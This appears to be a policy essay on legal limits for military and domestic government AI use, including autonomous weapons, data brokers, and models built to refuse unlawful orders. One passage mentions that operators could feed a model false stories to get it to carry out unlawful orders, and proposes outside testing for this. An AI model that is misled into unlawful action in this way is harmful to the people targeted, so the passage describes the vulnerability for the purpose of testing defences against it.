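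Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on AI and government, warns that a country that only regulates AI will lose to China, and that one that only automates its army and executive may never be free again. He recommends modernising the forces and strengthening oversight of them at the same time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called such guardrails "fully compatible" with military use of AI in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which it sent to the armed services committees of Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, goes further and argues that the country needs limits on the Pentagon's AI in order to win the race with China, according to her office. Her claim is harder to support than the claim that limits do no harm.

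### What the Pentagon and the developers report

Neither the Pentagon nor any developer seems to have published an estimate of how much such limits would weaken defence. The Pentagon's own statements suggest the effect would be very small. When Slotkin introduced a bill to ban three uses of AI, the Pentagon replied that it already complied with the guardrails she wanted, according to a news report carried by Newswav. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026) likewise reports that the Pentagon says its guidelines already forbid mass surveillance and weapons that decide to kill on their own.

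If so, a law would take away only the Pentagon's freedom to change its guidelines, which it may value. In June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The problems officials complained of during the dispute with Anthropic came mostly from a supplier's veto. A statute avoids them because it binds every supplier equally and nobody can amend it during an operation.

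Anthropic said in February that, to its knowledge, its two limits on Claude's use had not affected any government mission. This is weak evidence, because the company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The war with Iran provides stronger evidence, because Claude was in use inside Maven while both limits remained in place. US forces still reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In a court declaration, the Pentagon's AI chief said xAI's Grok contributed to the work behind more than 2,000 strikes in 96 hours.

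The two limits did not prevent a very fast air campaign, but people approved the targets of the aircraft and missiles it relied on. The ban on killing without human control would matter much more in a war between drone swarms that jam each other's radios.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so it is unclear how much human judgment went into each. More judgment might not require many people. If a trained officer spent ten minutes on every target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. A force that can launch such a campaign can probably find 21 officers, though they would have to work in parallel and avoid simply agreeing with the machine.

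Some limits could make a force stronger. In early tests of Maven's software on tanks, human analysts were right 84 percent of the time, far more often than the software. Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon to show that an AI system for using force makes no more errors than trained people. That rule would have kept the early software out of any decision to fire, which should not have made an army worse at hitting tanks.

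### Six proposals

Six limits come up repeatedly, and Amodei's June essay contains a version of all of them.

| Proposal | What it would block | Who would enforce it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the data-broker loophole | Tracking citizens without a judge's approval | Judges and inspectors | The House passed a ban in 2024, but it never became law |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons at home | A few officials using drones against citizens | Courts, and the officers who get the order | No ban that covers the police is close to passing |
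| Make such weapons answer to courts and legislatures | A commander ignoring both | A judge or legal panel with an off switch | Senate text leaves the switch with commanders |
| Build AI that refuses unlawful orders | Machines doing what soldiers would refuse to do | Independent testers | Senate text requires lawful use, without requiring refusal |
| Give people equal access to AI | The government overwhelming people in legal cases | Ordinary judges | An idea in an essay |
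| Admit only countries that reject AI repression to a coalition | Members repressing their own people | Other members, by withholding chips | An idea in an essay |

Alongside the essay, Anthropic published draft legislation on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial money for both. Amodei announced nothing similar for these six, so their progress has depended on other people.

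### The data-broker loophole

The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Guariglia wants the current Congress to pass it. Meanwhile, the office that oversees the spy agencies has created a single marketplace where they can more easily buy data from brokers.

Under the ban, agencies could still buy data about foreigners abroad. The difficulty is that some files mix Americans' data with foreigners', and a phone's location record does not give its owner's nationality. Before an analyst sees a file, software could delete the records of every phone that is regularly in the United States overnight. This would also delete data on some foreign spies in the country, but the FBI can get a warrant for them.

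The little evidence available suggests that limits at home weaken defence abroad only slightly. While the FBI was not buying location data, its leaders did not publicly cite a case that failed as a result. The phone records programme that the National Security Agency shut down in 2019 had yielded almost nothing new. British agencies work under a warrant rule for files they buy, though they found the paperwork a burden.

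Defenders of letting agencies buy Americans' data from brokers can object that, without these purchases, a Chinese agency could buy what the FBI may not. Banning sales to foreign adversaries is a better remedy, and in 2024 Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia. The ban helps keep data from soldiers' phones out of those countries' hands, which the Pentagon does not achieve by buying the data itself.

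### Weapons that answer to somebody else

Amodei's ban on fully autonomous weapons at home would also bind the police. It would do little to weaken defence abroad because it leaves foreign use alone. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, goes further in a bill that would stop the Pentagon from developing offensive fully autonomous weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026). That could weaken defence considerably against an enemy who jams radio links. Like Gillibrand, Vice President Vance wants people to decide, and has said of war that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

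A domestic ban on autonomous weapons needs careful wording to avoid prohibiting drone defences. A gun that protects an airport from a drone swarm may have to fire before anyone can approve each shot, but it shoots at drones, not people. The law could forbid autonomous attacks on people and still allow such guns. The Pentagon's current directive already exempts supervised defences against sudden mass attacks from its senior review.

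A president willing to seize power would also be willing to break this law. The ban would still help, because anyone ordered to violate it would clearly see that the order was illegal. General Kwak did not pass on Yoon's order in Seoul because he was sure it was illegal. The ban would help less if fewer people had to receive such an order.

Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary permit autonomous killing by written waiver, a power he may not delegate, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). In a war, lifting the limit would therefore take one signature. The limit would do little to prevent a self-coup, since the president appoints the secretary, and Yoon's defence minister allegedly helped him attempt one. Requiring a judge or a committee chair to sign the waiver too would protect citizens better and take perhaps a few hours longer.

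The text that has advanced furthest is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to Liang, it would require weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to record how they chose targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. These are good rules against malfunction and carelessness, but they do not help against a commander who misuses the weapons, because he would have all the controls.

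The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy and would create a command for robotic forces. Senators who receive classified briefings evidently did not think the limits would cripple the weapons.

Amodei wants a check on military AI that commanders do not control. A court or legal panel might have an off switch, or developers might train the systems to obey court orders and legislation. An enemy would try to steal or imitate such a switch. Jamming is a worse problem, because it would disable drones designed to stop when they lose contact and prevent a judge from stopping those designed to carry on.

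Permission that expires would avoid some of this. A drone force could receive a code that lasts 30 days, and a court or Congress could refuse the next one. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s and still deter attacks, though the president, rather than a court or Congress, controls those codes. The remaining risk, whose size nobody knows, is that a code lapses at a bad moment or an enemy corrupts the system that issues it.

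### AI that refuses

The Pentagon seems to fear AI refusing orders more than any other limit. The harm a refusal does depends on when it comes. Suppose a model checked the legality of 2,000 planned strikes over four days and wrongly refused one lawful order in 100. Officers would have to decide 20 cases themselves, about five a day. The same error rate in a system that intercepts missiles could kill a ship's crew. Developers could therefore build refusal into planning systems and leave it out of systems used in the last seconds of a defence.

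Operators can lie to a model, so someone outside the chain of command would have to test its refusals by telling it false stories. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is the natural choice, but this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The Senate bills mostly leave legal judgment to people. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to check that a system's output complies with American and international law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asked Congress for a clearer process for soldiers who receive orders that may be unlawful (POGO, 2026). Such a process would be useful for AI too, because someone has to receive the objection when a model refuses an order.

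### Legal help and allies

Amodei's equal-access proposal would let anyone facing a prosecution, a fine or similar action use AI at least as capable as the government's in that case. He suggests doing this by extending the right to a lawyer or the law on administrative procedure. The proposal would barely weaken defence abroad, since an agency with a secret model could use an ordinary one for domestic cases.

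The proposal might do more than it seems to, because a capable AI lawyer would make suing the government cheaper. Homeland Security gave up its 2017 attempt to identify the person behind a Twitter account when the company sued, but few account holders can afford to sue. However, the right begins only when the government acts openly against someone, so it would not help a person in a secret file.

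A democracy could lose allies if it sets conditions on coalition membership. Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine, used spyware on its opposition in 2019. Expelling it would have weakened Europe's defence. NATO faced a similar choice in 1949 and admitted Portugal, then a dictatorship.

Partial penalties do less damage to an alliance than expulsion. The European Union has withheld money from Poland and Hungary over the independence of their courts without expelling either. Common Dreams recounts that in September 2025 Microsoft ended one Israeli military intelligence unit's access to its cloud, after reports that the unit was using it for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The alliance between the United States and Israel continued. A coalition could likewise withhold chips from one offending agency.

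Pending bills cover only half of the coalition plan. The two that Amodei names, MATCH and OVERWATCH, are meant to keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. He mentions none that would make allies give up using AI for repression.

### The defence bill

Most of the current proposals depend on the annual defence bill (NDAA). Slotkin's bill had not advanced since she introduced it in March, and Gillibrand's had no co-sponsors when Defense One covered it in *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Both senators hoped to add their text to the NDAA. Slotkin expected to succeed, telling NOTUS that "base text means there's agreement" (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). But the committee mainly used the Reed and Coons text, which is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. It also included parts of Senator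 Mark Kelly's bill on "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

The House version, which passed 216 to 212 on 22 July, gives the Pentagon more discretion and mostly requires it to update its own directive. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed, so negotiators had to work from the committee's draft. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include robust guardrails in the final version.

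In mid-November, lawmakers were still fighting over the defense bill, including its provisions on joint weapons development (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Republicans had weeks left before a Democratic majority took over (Brest 2026, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 has to be reintroduced.

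Even the strictest of these bills is vaguely worded and limits only the Department of Defense. Responsible Statecraft quotes a critic, González, who calls it misleading to say that the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. Its account of Slotkin's bill supports that criticism, because the bill forbids autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Pentagon already uses and has never clearly defined. The limits on the Department of Defense cover the National Security Agency but not the FBI or Homeland Security, which do most of the domestic work.

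### Where foreign and domestic use share one system

These limits are cheap when an agency can tell a foreign use from a domestic one. In three areas it often cannot.

**Incidental collection.** Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches messages collected under Section 702 for information about an American. If the search is meant to protect that American, he or she could consent instead. Warrants for the 3,934 search terms that concerned people under investigation in 2025 would mean about 16 applications each working day. That would burden a small court and could delay urgent cases, though an emergency exception would prevent some of the delay. Fisher suggests that judges and legislators use AI to keep up with the executive, and using it to sort these applications would be a modest start.

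The warrant would not solve the problem of a model that reads every message, because an agency that wants foreign intelligence from the whole collection has to let the model read the Americans' half of each conversation too. The law could stop the model from reporting on the Americans, but this would sometimes hide a real accomplice.

With a warrant, agencies can follow a known terrorism suspect and his contacts, but a ban on mass surveillance would stop them from searching the whole population for unknown suspects. Such a search would flag mostly innocent people, as would a search for protest organisers. If 100 of 260 million American adults were planning attacks, and a model classified 99 percent of people correctly, it would flag 99 plotters and 2.6 million innocent people. If AI could profile each person for $3, an agency could investigate all 2.6 million for about $8 million. Better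 models would find more of the plotters this way. A democracy that bans mass surveillance therefore accepts a small additional risk of attack, and supporters of the ban should admit that.

Cyber defence is the clearest case of a domestic limit weakening defence against foreign attackers. The Russian hackers who broke into American agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020 worked partly from servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency may not freely monitor traffic. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the agency, told senators in 2021 that adversaries were exploiting this blind spot. Letting the agency watch domestic networks would close it, but would also give the agency the means to read much of what Americans do online. Companies that run the networks could instead watch for attacks and share technical details, such as the addresses and code that attackers use,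 without sharing anyone's messages, though this is slower and depends on the companies noticing the attacks.

Guariglia also wants agencies to report every software flaw they find. An agency that discloses a flaw loses a way into foreign computers, but AI is making that loss smaller. In 2017, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, estimated that other people rediscovered only about 6 percent of secret flaws in a year. When AI agents search everybody's code, rivals will find the same flaws sooner, so a secret flaw will be less useful to the agency and more dangerous to everyone else. Requiring disclosure would then protect people at home and strengthen the country's defence.

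### Testing Amodei's rule

Amodei's rule allows every defensive use of AI "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". It clearly forbids a government from using AI to list its critics, but it is much less helpful in disputed cases.

An official could say that the spy agencies' data marketplace is unlike China's practice because American agencies buy people's data lawfully and answer to Congress, while China's agencies simply take it. A civil-liberties lawyer could reply that the resulting files look the same. Both could be applying the rule sincerely, because it doesn't specify which similarities count.

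It is harder to say whether the rule allows propaganda aimed at foreigners. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine. Russia and China run similar campaigns, so the rule seems to forbid such propaganda. But Amodei calls mass propaganda illegitimate in a passage about abuses within democracies. He also wants intelligence services to undermine autocracies from the inside, which would be difficult without trying to influence people there.

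Amodei is also unclear about surveillance abroad. He would in some cases count large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. The National Security Agency collects foreigners' communications on an enormous scale, and Anthropic lets the government use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. He presumably thinks these activities are different, but the difference is not clear from the rule.

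Amodei's own verdicts seem to rest on considerations other than his rule. He forbids domestic surveillance and propaganda because he sees no legitimate use for them, and he worries about autonomous weapons because so few people could control them. Those reasons suggest more useful questions: whether the tool is aimed at the government's own population, how many people must cooperate to use it, and who outside the executive can see what it does and stop it. The data marketplace does badly on all three. Automatic missile defence does well on the first, and the others matter less for a weapon that can only hit missiles. The fake accounts in the Philippines were aimed at foreigners, so these questions would mostly give no reason to forbid them. The questions can be used to settle more cases than Amodei's rule, but they protect foreigners less. Whether that is acceptable is a question of values.

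Someone also has to apply any rule of this kind. If agency lawyers apply it in secret, they will rarely conclude that their own agency resembles China's.

### How to measure the cost

The intelligence agencies could give the congressional committees a list of every case in the past five years in which purchased data about Americans, or a warrantless search for information about one, revealed a foreign threat. Inspectors would check whether a warrant could have produced the same information in time. If it could not have done so in only two or three cases, that would mean the limits do little to weaken defence, as the phone records programme suggests. If there were several dozen such cases, civil-liberties groups would have to explain which attacks they would risk.

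Armed forces could use air-defence exercises to test how much requiring human approval weakens a defence. One crew would approve each shot, while another would approve only the area and period in which the system could fire. The attackers would send more and more drones and jam the radios. Comparing how many drones got past each crew would show at what point approving each shot would start to cause deaths in a real attack, and Congress could limit the exception to those conditions.

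To test how well models refuse unlawful orders, military lawyers could assemble several thousand real orders from past wars, most of them lawful. They could then count how many lawful orders a model blocks and how many unlawful ones it still carries out after an operator gives it a false story.

An easier test is already under way. The Pentagon says it complies with the guardrails. If it does, it has little reason to resist a law that contains them. Its comments on the final defence bill and its rewritten Directive 3000.09 will show whether it means what it says. If the new directive drops the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", officials must expect to gain something from the change, and Congress can ask them what they expect to gain.
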